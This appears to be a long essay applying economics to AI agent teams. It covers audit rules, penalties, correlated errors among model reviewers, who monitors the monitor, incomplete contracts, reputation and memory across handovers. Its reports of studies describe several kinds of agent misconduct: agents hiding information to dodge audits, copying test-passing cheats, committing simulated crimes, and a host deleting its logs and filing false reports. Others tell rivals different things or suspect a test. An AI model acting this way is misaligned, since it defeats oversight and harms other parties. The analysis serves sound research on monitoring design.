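A monitor that inspects only part of the work should choose at least some of it at random. If it inspects only the repairs that agents describe as risky, an agent can lower its chance of inspection by leaving risks out of its report. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examined this problem with models that had to report which factors had influenced their answers. A simulated rational agent hid factors when the chance of an audit depended on its report, but reported truthfully once a minimum number of audits took place regardless of what it reported. Five real language models tended to do the same, though the paper treats this as evidence only of the effect's direction.

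### What can count as a penalty

A fine has little effect on an agent that owns nothing. An operator can lower a model's score during training, which changes the weights and so affects every later copy. The operator can also take away a tool or shut down an instance, which prevents further breaches even if the agent is indifferent to the penalty. If the agent belongs to a vendor, the client can refuse to pay, which gives the vendor a reason to fix the agent. But a penalty imposed while an agent is working can change its behaviour only if it appears in the agent's context window and the model responds to it. If the operator then clears the window, the next instance starts with no memory of the penalty.

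*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested penalties of this kind in a simulated town of ten agents. All ten ran on the same Grok model, which the researchers chose because an earlier simulation with Grok agents had turned violent. In each simulated hour, every agent took a turn with 39 tools for actions such as talking, working and voting. Four of the tools let agents commit crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance and carried out 79 runs, each lasting two or three simulated days.

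Some towns prevented crime by checking each action against a fixed rule before it took effect. The rule blocked all four crime tools, and in eight runs with this rule the agents attempted 124 crimes and committed none. Other towns allowed crimes but punished them when a victim or witness made a report that could be proven.

Punishment was much less effective. At first agents could report crimes only at the police station, and few made the trip. Across five runs, the towns with ordinary punishment had 267 crimes, compared with 191 in towns with no enforcement. The researchers then let agents report from anywhere and ran two versions of the town five times each. In one, the chance of proving a crime matched the rate at which police in New South Wales, Australia, take legal action over that kind of offence. In the other, a signed record of every action supplied the proof.

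| | Ordinary proof | Signed record |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes reported | 32% | 33% |
| Reports proven | 42% | 92% |
| Crimes by the other nine agents | 28 | 11 |

The last row leaves out an agent called Anchor, which committed 86 percent of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour. Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning Anchor treated a report against it as more conflict. Reporting could also be risky, since offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

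The deterrence condition helps explain why the sanctions failed. Intimidation, the most common crime, gained the offender 80 points of influence, while a sanction took away 210. If agents report a third of crimes and the signed record proves every genuine report, the expected penalty is 0.33 × 210, or about 69 points. With ordinary proof, it is about 34. At that reporting rate, offenders in both towns could therefore expect to gain more influence from intimidation than they lost. To remove that advantage, agents would have had to report at least 38 percent of cases with the signed record, and 78 percent without it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions did not deter the agents that received them, but these sanctions would not have deterred a calculating human either. A heavier penalty might have worked, although Anchor's stated reasoning makes that doubtful.

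The drop from 28 to 11 crimes among the other agents has more than one possible cause. Agents in the town with the signed record also read in their instructions that "a reported crime is always proven", and this warning alone might have caused the drop. With five runs of each version, one model and one dominant offender, the study can't show how agents in general respond to punishment.

A penalty may also influence the agents that see it. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents could read in the shared record that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and that the cheat's author had been penalized. The share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. Since the record mentioned both the reversal and the penalty, the experiment can't separate their effects.

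Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The rejected code gave them a method that passed the tests. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record didn't say whether the system had accepted the work, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

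### When copies check each other

The detection rate depends on who checks the work, and an operator may try to raise it by using several reviewers. If three reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults independently, all three will miss the same fault 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³).

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses are faults that all three miss, perhaps because they are copies of one model. These shared misses make up 10 percent of all faults. Each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the remaining faults, so all three miss another 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 0.1 percent of all faults. In total, about 10 percent of faults get past all three, more than twelve times as many as would get past independent reviewers. Adding a hundred more copies would not bring the figure below 10 percent.

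The three reviewers detect 90 percent of breaches overall, but this average understates how much their shared misses weaken deterrence. For the kinds of breach that none of them can recognize, *d* is zero, so no inspection rate or penalty satisfies the deterrence condition.

Statisticians describe the loss of independence with an effective number of reviewers:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the actual number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. In the example with shared misses, ρ is 0.44, so the three reviewers are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

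Correlations among real models can be at least this high, even when different companies built them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models questions such as whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

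| Judges | Number | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

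In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. Human annotators' errors were more independent, with effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8 by the same measure.

Models share errors in other kinds of work too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from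 different companies.

Most of these figures compare different models, and copies of one model probably share more errors. In the closest test to copies, Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model with different random seeds. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models in the same test. That is below the 0.56 for the three leading models, so a shared base model can't be the only cause of shared errors.

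Mixing strong and weak models makes errors more independent, but it doesn't always improve decisions. The 11 judges in the table had the highest effective number, yet their majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, while the three leading models reached 93.3 percent. An operator can instead vary what each reviewer sees, as Cursor did with its three kinds of reviewer, or use a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. For example, a program that makes a test payment will detect that payments fail even if every agent has misread the code. But a test written by an agent may leave out the same cases that the reviewers overlook.

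### Who monitors the monitor

An operator that doesn't trust its reviewers can appoint an auditor above them. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) suggests that an AI auditor may add little. The auditor was told that there might be no fault and that reporting none could be correct. It mostly repeated other agents' alarms and made almost no allegations of its own. In teams of Claude agents, it blamed someone in 63 percent of the cases where an agent had raised a false alarm and there was no fault, compared with 40 percent of the cases with a real fault.

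Monitoring is even harder when the monitor belongs to one of the parties it judges. In the last of their four studies, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organizations. One organization hosted the town and could block crimes, kept the only log and ruled on every report. While the host was honest, nobody committed a crime. The researchers then programmed the host to allow its own agents' crimes, delete them from the log and file false reports against the other organizations. Over five runs, its agents committed 71 crimes. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents made and all 55 of its own false reports.

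In another version, each organization held its own copy of the record, and an action took effect only if both of the other organizations approved it. The same attempts at cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions. The researchers expected this, because the cheating organization had no vote on its own agents' actions. They did not test what would happen if two organizations conspired against the third, or if agents attacked the software. They also have an interest in the result, since two of them designed the system that keeps the shared record and all three designed the rules that check its entries. They published their code and data.

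The researchers expected the dishonest host's victims to stop reporting it or to retaliate. Instead, agents in the two honest organizations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although no complaint had succeeded. None of them proposed removing the host's agents from the town, which they could have done.

Alchian and Demsetz trusted the owner to monitor carefully because carelessness would cost the owner money. The dishonest host had nothing to lose by cheating, but its false convictions harmed the other two organizations. Giving each of those two a copy of the record and a vote let them check the host themselves. A company that runs all its own agents has no separate organization inside it to do this, so the person with a reason to check the monitor is whoever its mistakes harm.

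## Incomplete contracts, trust and reputation

A monitor needs a rule to check work against, and no contract covers everything that might happen. Suppose a vendor's agent maintains a company's code under a contract that sets a price, a response time and tests that every repair must pass. Three months later, the vendor wants to train its next model on its agent's notes on the code. The contract doesn't mention training, so someone has to decide whether to allow it. The economics of incomplete contracts is largely about who should make such decisions.

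### Why contracts leave gaps

Some gaps in contracts are oversights, but *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects other reasons for them from economics and law. Drafting takes effort, so it can be easier to ignore an unlikely event. The parties may leave out something they can both observe, such as whether the agent's notes are any good, because they can't prove it to a court. They may prefer to wait until they know more and then renegotiate. One party may also keep quiet about a likely problem because raising it would reveal private information.

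Even a contract that looks complete may not capture what the parties meant. If a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars, the buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas, and the farmer doesn't intend to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop.

AI agents could draft longer contracts at little cost, which would close some of these gaps. Longer contracts would not help with facts that a court can't verify, and agents may also agree to terms without giving much weight to their later effects. In an experiment in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), AI voters decided whether to pass a law that would remove a member of their group. They approved it 8 percent of the time when a preview named the victim, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would happen only in a future crisis.

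### Residual control and hold-up

In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart (2016) recalls that he and fellow economist Sanford Grossman asked in 1983 why one firm would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. They concluded that the buyer gains residual control, the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open, and they identified this right with ownership of the assets involved. Hart later developed the theory with John Moore.

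Residual control affects who is willing to invest. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Hart, Nobel Laureate* (2016) gives the example of a mine that can treat its coal to suit one factory. Once the mine has paid for the treatment, the factory can insist on a lower price if nobody else wants coal treated that way. Economists call this hold-up. A mine owner who expects it may not treat the coal, even when the treatment would be worth more than it costs.

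Like the treated coal, the agent's notes are useful to only one customer. Suppose the vendor could spend $2,500 to have its agent write much better notes, which would save the company $6,000. The company could also spend $4,000 to have its engineers explain the history of the code, and adding their explanations to the notes would save it another $7,000. Neither side can prove to a court how good the notes or the explanations are, so the contract can't require either investment.

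If the vendor owns the notes, the company needs the vendor's permission to use them, and I assume the two bargain and split the savings equally. If the company owns the notes, it can give them to a rival vendor and keep all the savings.

| Who owns the notes | Better notes | Explanations | Net gain |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The vendor | Yes, as the vendor pays 2,500 and gets 3,000 | No, as the company would pay 4,000 and get 3,500 | 3,500 |
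| The company | No, as the vendor would pay 2,500 and get nothing | Yes, as the company pays 4,000 and gets 7,000 | 3,000 |
| The company, which also runs the agent | Yes, as the company pays 2,500 and gets 6,000 | Yes, as the company pays 4,000 and gets 7,000 | 6,500 |

A client that keeps the files can make vendors compete for its business, but the table shows a drawback, because a vendor that can't profit from good notes has little reason to produce them. If the client and vendor stay separate, control should go to the one whose efforts not covered by the contract matter more, which is the vendor with these numbers.

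The agent takes no part in this bargaining. It did the work that ties the two companies together, but it owns neither the notes nor any share of the savings, so only its operator can lose from hold-up. This strengthens the case for the last row of the table. When a firm of people buys its supplier, the supplier's staff become employees and may stop making efforts that no longer benefit them, whereas an agent has no such benefit to lose. The company would still have to be able to recognize good notes, because an agent might learn to write notes that only look thorough.

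Hart and Moore's extension of the theory supports a similar conclusion. According to VoxEU, it suggests that a single owner should hold highly complementary assets. Notes written for one model and an agent set up to use them may well be complementary in this sense.

The theory's foundations are less secure than its influence suggests. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged Hart's first explanation of why contracts are incomplete. They argued that parties who can foresee their possible gains and losses can often write an effective contract even if they can't describe what would cause those gains and losses. Hart spent years looking for a better explanation.

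### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Developers leave similar gaps in the reward function, the rule that scores an agent's results during training. Hadfield and Koh's comparison of training to contracts goes back to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who matched the reasons contracts are incomplete with reasons rewards go wrong. Designers can't think of every situation, they stop adding detail when it no longer seems worth the effort, and they can't reward what no known method can measure. OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to collect points by circling around the targets and never finished the race.

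Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They ask why incomplete contracts between people work as well as they do. Suppose a removal worker is paid for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the worker walks around the vase anyway, because breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing future jobs or feeling ashamed. Courts and customs have in effect added a term to the contract. A robot whose reward depends only on the number of boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

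A designer can't list every implied term in advance. It may be right to break the vase if the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, but wrong if those patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that aligned agents will need a way to consult the norms around them, as people do.

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people expect of each other, so they can fill in many implied terms. They miss others. Cursor, for example, had to tell its browser-building agents which software libraries not to use.

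According to contract theory, strong incentives can also do harm. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better. Likewise, a developer who wants readable code as well as passing tests may do better with a weaker reward for the tests. Vaid's experiments show that cheating can occur when only visible tests count.

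### Contracts that enforce themselves

Agents can also make contracts with each other. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studied this with small programs that learned by trial and error, several years before similar experiments with language-model agents became common. It started from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table shows one player's reward.

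| This player's choice | The other player's choice | No contract | With the contract |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | −1 | −1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | −1.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −3 | −1.5 |
| Defect | Defect | −2 | −2 |

Without a contract, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both defect and each gets −2. The contract requires a player who defects to pay the other 1.5, and if both defect, the payments cancel out. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. Both players have a reason to sign, since each expects −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

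Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If agents can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every stable outcome gives the group the highest possible total reward. The proof requires a single agent to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the guarantee no longer holds if several agents can make offers. The agent making the offer keeps the entire gain, and the others end up no better off than without a contract.

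They then trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In one, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. A contract let one agent pay the rest for each piece of waste they removed. With a training method designed for contracts, groups in the three more complex games nearly always did at least as well as a single controller in charge of every agent. The exception was a harvesting game with two agents, who had so much space that they hardly competed.

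These contracts change the agents' rewards automatically, so no agent can refuse to pay. The researchers also chose in advance what each contract could cover. Software can enforce a payment for each piece of waste because it can count the pieces. It can't easily enforce a payment for good notes, so the vendor and the company still have their original problem.

### Promises without a court

People often keep agreements that no court would enforce, because they value future dealings with each other. Economists call such an agreement a relational contract. Suppose the vendor has promised not to raise its price once the company depends on it. The vendor would gain *G* once by breaking the promise, but the company would then leave for good. Continuing the relationship is worth *V* to the vendor in each future period.

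The vendor gives the next period a weight of *d*, which is its patience multiplied by the chance that the two will deal with each other again. The next period is then worth *dV* today, the one after it *d*²*V*, and so on. Added together, the future is worth

*V*(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = *V* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

The vendor has no reason to break its promise as long as

*G* ≤ *V* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

If the gain from breaking a promise is 30 and each future period is worth 10, then *d*/(1 − *d*) must be at least 3, so *d* must be at least 0.75. A vendor that values the next period at 95 percent of the present one, and expects an 80 percent chance of further business, has a *d* of 0.76, which is barely enough for it to keep its promise. If the chance of further business drops to 70 percent, *d* is about 0.67, and the vendor keeps its promise only if the gain from breaking it is about 20 or less.

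The calculation assumes that one breach ends the relationship forever, which game theorists call a grim trigger. A company that forgives the vendor after a few months threatens a smaller loss, so *d* has to be higher for the vendor to keep its promise. If both sides know when the relationship will end, the vendor will break its promise in the final period because it has nothing left to lose. Both sides can foresee this, so good behaviour in the period before brings no future reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

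An instance that stops running when it finishes its task is always in its final period. Its *d* is zero, so it has a reason to break any promise it would gain by breaking. If a successor inherits its reputation, however, a breach reduces what later instances can achieve. This requires the partner to recognize the successor as responsible for earlier promises, and a record of those promises to survive the reset.

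Even then, the instance making the choice has to take into account a loss that falls on its successor. The operator has a reason to avoid that loss because it will run both instances, but the instance will act on that reason only if its training or instructions lead it to. Human firms face a similar problem when an employee is about to leave, which they handle by making promises in the firm's name. For example, a bank still owes its depositors money after the clerk who opened their accounts retires.

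An operator could also escape a bad reputation by giving its agent a new name. Partners can discourage this by offering newcomers worse terms, so that an established name is worth keeping, or by tying the agent's name to a legal identity that is harder to replace.

### Five agents and one machine

*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether coding agents make and keep promises while busy with other work. Each of five agents had to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. They had documentation and a working copy, but had to run the copy to find out what it did, and all five shared one machine. In the basic version, each agent had a private deadline of 25 minutes per task and 1,000 credits to bid for time. A run contained up to four tasks in a row.

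Before using the machine, the agents stated which place in the queue they wanted, for how long, and what they would pay. They could then exchange private messages before each voted on an order. They had instructions to decide mainly by price, and Kumar and colleagues were interested in the other rules they added. The researchers call a rule or commitment an "institution" if the agents devise it themselves and it continues to shape how they share the machine in later rounds.

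The more than 1,500 logs contain many such arrangements. In one run, two agents each bid 350 credits for 240 seconds at the front of the queue, and one gave way because of a commitment from an earlier round. An agent that kept its side of a deal reasoned that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Another proposed settling ties by task number, and an agent in a later round cited this as the established rule. Agents also made concessions to others in trouble. A GLM-5.2 agent with the highest bid let a rival go first because the rival needed 175 seconds and had less than one second to spare.

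Such behaviour depended heavily on the model. The table shows the percentage of negotiation rounds during the first task in which each behaviour appeared.

| Model | Trading favours | Forming coalitions | Protecting a reputation | Excluding outsiders |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 30 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 1 | 6 |
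| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top four are large models released in or after June 2026. The others are older or built to be cheap, and they mostly relied on familiar scheduling rules, such as letting the shortest job go first. Age can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.6 Luna is also recent. Reasoning for longer made its tactics more varied but produced no favours or coalitions. Kimi K3 is more than twice the size of Kimi K2.6, so size may matter too, although the two GLM models are about equally large and behave alike.

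Agents also needed memory. When Kumar and colleagues removed it from GLM-5.3, agents went from trading favours in 18 percent of rounds and forming coalitions in 27 percent to doing neither. The condition for a relational contract implies this result, since an agent that will forget a breach can't punish it. They conclude that institutions require memory across tasks. However, the figures with memory match those from a single task, so the comparison is stronger evidence that agents need to remember earlier rounds of the same task. Kumar and colleagues ran this comparison on only one model.

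When agents could change their bids during a negotiation, their use of rules rose from 33 percent in the first task to 73 percent in the third, but it fell from 48 to 37 percent when bids were fixed. One likely reason is that a standing rule saves the effort of haggling over every bid. Coase gave a similar reason for replacing many separate bargains with one employment contract.

Cooperation between some agents could harm others. In an exclusionary coalition, agents favoured a partner over a rival with a similar request and circumstances. If these agents had worked for different customers, some customers would have lost machine time to a deal nobody had authorized. Even a polite agreement to take turns can resemble bid rotation, in which cartel members arrange who will win each auction. In rare cases, an agent told two others different things to stop them from working together.

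The arrangements often broke down. Later in a run, agents offered higher bids instead of favours, and some relationships ended in bidding wars. The design may have contributed, because after each task agents wrote a report that encouraged them to drop any strategy that hadn't finished the job. No model completed a program in the first task, so even a helpful arrangement could look like a failure.

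Extra money gave an agent an uncertain advantage. One GLM-5.3 agent that started with 500 more credits than the rest won the front place in 45 percent of rounds while it still had most of its budget, but in 11 percent after it had spent most of it. A GPT-5.6 Luna agent with the same extra credits still won 53 percent of rounds when its budget was low.

The way Kumar and colleagues classified behaviour limits what these percentages can show. They gave a language model the logs together with research on economics and game theory, and it proposed more than 30 categories. The researchers reviewed these by hand and kept 21. Three language models then sorted the rounds into the categories, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also under study. A model that has been given research on coalitions may mistake ordinary politeness for a coalition.

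The categories also depend largely on what agents wrote. Newer models may simply explain themselves at greater length, and price alone might have put many of the agents that spoke of honour and reputation in the same order. Comparing each actual queue with the one the bids would have produced would help test this. Kumar and colleagues have not yet established whether the agents' institutions made the group more productive or shared the machine more fairly. The study does show that a change of model can introduce rules that the system's operator never chose.

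### Reputation among strangers

The agents in SCARCE met the same four rivals repeatedly. In a large market, two agents may meet only once, but a breach can still hurt the offender if future partners hear about it.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers told some agents to care about the group and others to look after themselves. After each meeting, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner, could gossip about that partner, and decided whether to keep it as a contact. The table uses figures from the January 2026 version of the study and shows the rate of cooperation at the end of five runs in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving scheme and an investment game.

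| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Agents' own assessments of one another mattered much more than gossip. About 90 percent of the gossip in the energy-saving scheme was positive, so agents got few warnings about whom to avoid. Agents with good reputations formed clusters and cut off those that defected.

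Reputation was much less effective in a more demanding test. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation in four games. Each of the six models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, had instructions to maximize its own points. A score of 0 percent is the result when everyone defects, and 100 percent is the result when everyone cooperates.

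| Arrangement | How it works | Result |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | Agents play once | 7% |
| Detailed reputation | Partners change, and agents also see the records of a partner's past partners | 23% |
| Simple reputation | Partners change, and agents see each new partner's record | 32% |
| Repetition | The same agents keep playing | 59% |
| Mediation | Agents can let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 70% |
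| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% |

Repetition achieved only 59 percent even though the incentives supported cooperation. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3, and two defectors get 1 each. An agent that defects against a cooperator gains 1 point once but can lose 1 point in every later round. The chance of another round was 0.8, which means four more rounds on average, so the expected loss could be four times the gain. Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation could be stable in all four games with these settings.

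Some agents nevertheless defected in the first round, before anyone had given them a reason to. When partners changed, agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In a further test with reputation, agents cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the relational-contract condition predicts. The condition identifies when a calculating agent would not lose by keeping its word, but it predicted these models' behavior poorly.

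Several differences could explain why Ren and colleagues found so much more cooperation. Some of their agents had instructions to value the group, and all of them could choose their partners, so an agent could leave a partner it distrusted. In CoopEval, agents were paired at random, so the only way to punish a defector was to defect as well, which damaged the punisher's own record. Agents cooperated even less when given information about past partners, although this should have helped them tell punishment from bad faith. An operator that wants reputation to work among agents should probably let them refuse to deal with each other.

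Competition between models might also help. Tewolde and colleagues simulated operators gradually switching to models that earn more points. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, the result rose to 99 percent or more, because models that cooperated selectively replaced those that did badly. Without any of these arrangements, the same switching made cooperation even rarer. The simulation included only six existing models, so it doesn't show how agents would fare against a newcomer designed to exploit them.

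Contracts produced the best average result, but the models did not benefit equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 percent, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 percent. Tewolde and colleagues observed that Claude could be too generous in its contracts with other models. An agreement that benefits the group may benefit one member far more than another, as with the single proposer in the theorem by Christoffersen and colleagues.

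### Agents that can read each other's code

Reputation is a substitute for knowing what a partner will do. A person can't inspect another person's intentions, but one program can sometimes read another. Hadfield and Koh point to the concept of program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Instead of choosing a move, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program and then choose. Suppose both submit a program with this rule:

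*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Under the payoffs in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points. A player who submits a different program fails the comparison, so the other program defects and leaves that player with at most 1 point. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable even if they meet only once. Because program equilibrium doesn't depend on *d*, it can work for short-lived instances, whose *d* of zero made the relational contract fail.

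For this to work with AI agents, each agent would have to verify the other's weights, instructions, tools, surrounding software and everything in its context window, not just compare two short texts. It would also need proof that the system it inspected was the one that would act, and that nobody would change the instructions in between. Companies usually keep the weights of their best models secret. Many systems also choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may answer the same prompt differently each time.

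Running on the same model is not enough to make agents cooperate. CoopEval included games between copies of the same model, and recent models defected almost every time when they played once with no arrangement to support cooperation. Identical weights could have made cooperation possible only if each copy had known that the other had the same weights and had committed itself to act on that knowledge.

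The exact-match test is also fragile, because two agents with equally cooperative instructions would both defect if a single word differed. Other researchers have therefore studied agents that predict each other's choices. If each agent fully simulates the other, this can lead to an endless loop, so the designer needs a way to stop it. A prediction may also fail if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test. In SCARCE, GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that its negotiation might be a test.

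Two companies could avoid much of this by having their agents leave part of the decision to a short program that both sides can read. For example, the program could hold the payment and release it to the vendor once the repaired code passes a test. Each side would then need to verify only the program and the machine that runs it, not the other's model. But a program short enough to check thoroughly won't cover most situations, and the companies will still have to agree on who decides those.

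## Memory and the replacement of members

A promise that no court enforces lasts only as long as someone remembers it. Much of the knowledge that keeps work going, such as the reason for an odd workaround in the code, is just as easy to forget. Many human organizations survive the constant loss of members largely because other members stay, but a team of agents may have no member who stays.

### How organizations outlive their members

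In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a firm stores most of its know-how in routines, the regular ways its members work together. When a software company releases a new version, for example, one engineer might stop further changes to the code, another run the tests, and a third phone the largest customer before the release. Nobody needs to know the whole routine, as long as each engineer knows one part and recognizes the signal to start it.

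Nelson and Winter wrote that organizations "remember by doing". Regular practice preserves a routine, and a manual can record only part of it because people can't fully describe their own skills. When one engineer leaves, the colleagues who worked most closely with them can teach the replacement and notice if a task is missed. This fails if the departing engineer was the only person who understood a step, or if everyone leaves at once. Nelson and Winter also compared a routine to a truce, because members with different interests have settled who does what and may not want to reopen the argument.

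A new organization has no established routines. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965), called the resulting risk of failure the "liability of newness". Members have to work out their roles while doing the job, often alongside strangers, and customers aren't yet used to dealing with the organization. About a fifth of new US businesses close within a year and about half within five, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The risk therefore falls with age, since only a third would last five years if a fifth of the remaining businesses closed every year (0.8⁵). Part of that fall may occur because the weakest businesses close first.

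Michael Hannan and John Freeman's *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) offers an explanation for why organizations that last are often slow to change. Customers and investors prefer an organization that performs reliably and can account for its decisions. Both require it to reproduce the same structure day after day, which makes the structure hard to change. Organizations with more inertia therefore tend to survive. An organization that changes something basic, such as its goals or its main technology, again faces some of the risks of a new organization, even if the change would eventually help.

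### What an instance leaves behind

An AI agent has its own kinds of departure, and each one leaves something different for whoever continues the work.

| Event | What disappears | What a successor can use |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The context window fills up | Details that the summary omits, often including the evidence for a conclusion | The summary and any files |
| The run ends | Everything in the context window that the agent didn't write down | Files, messages and logs |
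| The operator changes the model | The old model's skills and habits | The same files, which the new model may interpret differently |

An agent might find that payments fail if a time limit drops below 30 seconds, but write only "keep the payment time limit at 30 seconds" in its summary. The next instance won't know the reason for the limit, so if the payment provider later speeds up its service, the instance can't tell whether the limit still matters.

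A full log would preserve the reason, but reading it could take as much work as the original investigation. A short note is quicker to read but omits more. The best note for a successor would probably include the finding, the test that established it and the conditions that call for checking it again. Storing findings centrally, as in ScaleMAS, protects them when the agent that made them stops, but only if that agent published them first.

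### Twenty handovers

Suppose each handover preserves 95 percent of an agent's working knowledge, a figure invented for illustration. After *n* handovers, 0.95^*n* remains, which is about 60 percent after 10 and 36 percent after 20. The formula is the same as Williamson's for control loss, with successive instances in place of layers of management.

A single loss rate treats every fact as equally likely to disappear. If instead half the facts look so important that every agent keeps them, and each of the others has a 90 percent chance of surviving a handover, then 95 percent of the facts remain after the first handover and about 56 percent after 20. Every lost fact is one that some agent thought was minor. The reason for a 30-second limit, for example, could easily be among them.

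A shared record changes the calculation because a successor can read the original entry instead of a summary of a summary. Let *m* be the share of knowledge that survives in summaries, *r* the share that agents wrote into the record, and *f* the chance that an agent finds a recorded fact when it needs one. If these are independent, the share an agent can use is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *r* × *f*

With 80 percent of the original knowledge in the record (*r* = 0.8), the results are:

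| Handovers | Summaries only | Record that agents usually search well, *f* = 0.9 | Record that agents rarely consult, *f* = 0.1 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 5 | 77% | 94% | 79% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 72% | 9% |

As handovers continue, *m* approaches zero, so the result approaches *r* × *f*. Better summaries therefore delay the loss, but over hundreds of handovers an organization's memory depends on what its agents write down and whether later agents look it up.

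### Errors that stay in the record

A shared record also preserves mistakes. A false statement in a summary is as likely to drop out as a true one, so if each handover keeps 95 percent of the statements, a false one lasts for 20 handovers on average. In a permanent file, it stays until someone corrects it.

Suppose agents add one false entry every ten handovers and, at each handover, correct any given false entry with probability *c*. The number of false entries then settles at 0.1/*c*, which is 2 if *c* is 5 percent and 10 if *c* is 1 percent. If agents never correct anything, the number keeps growing.

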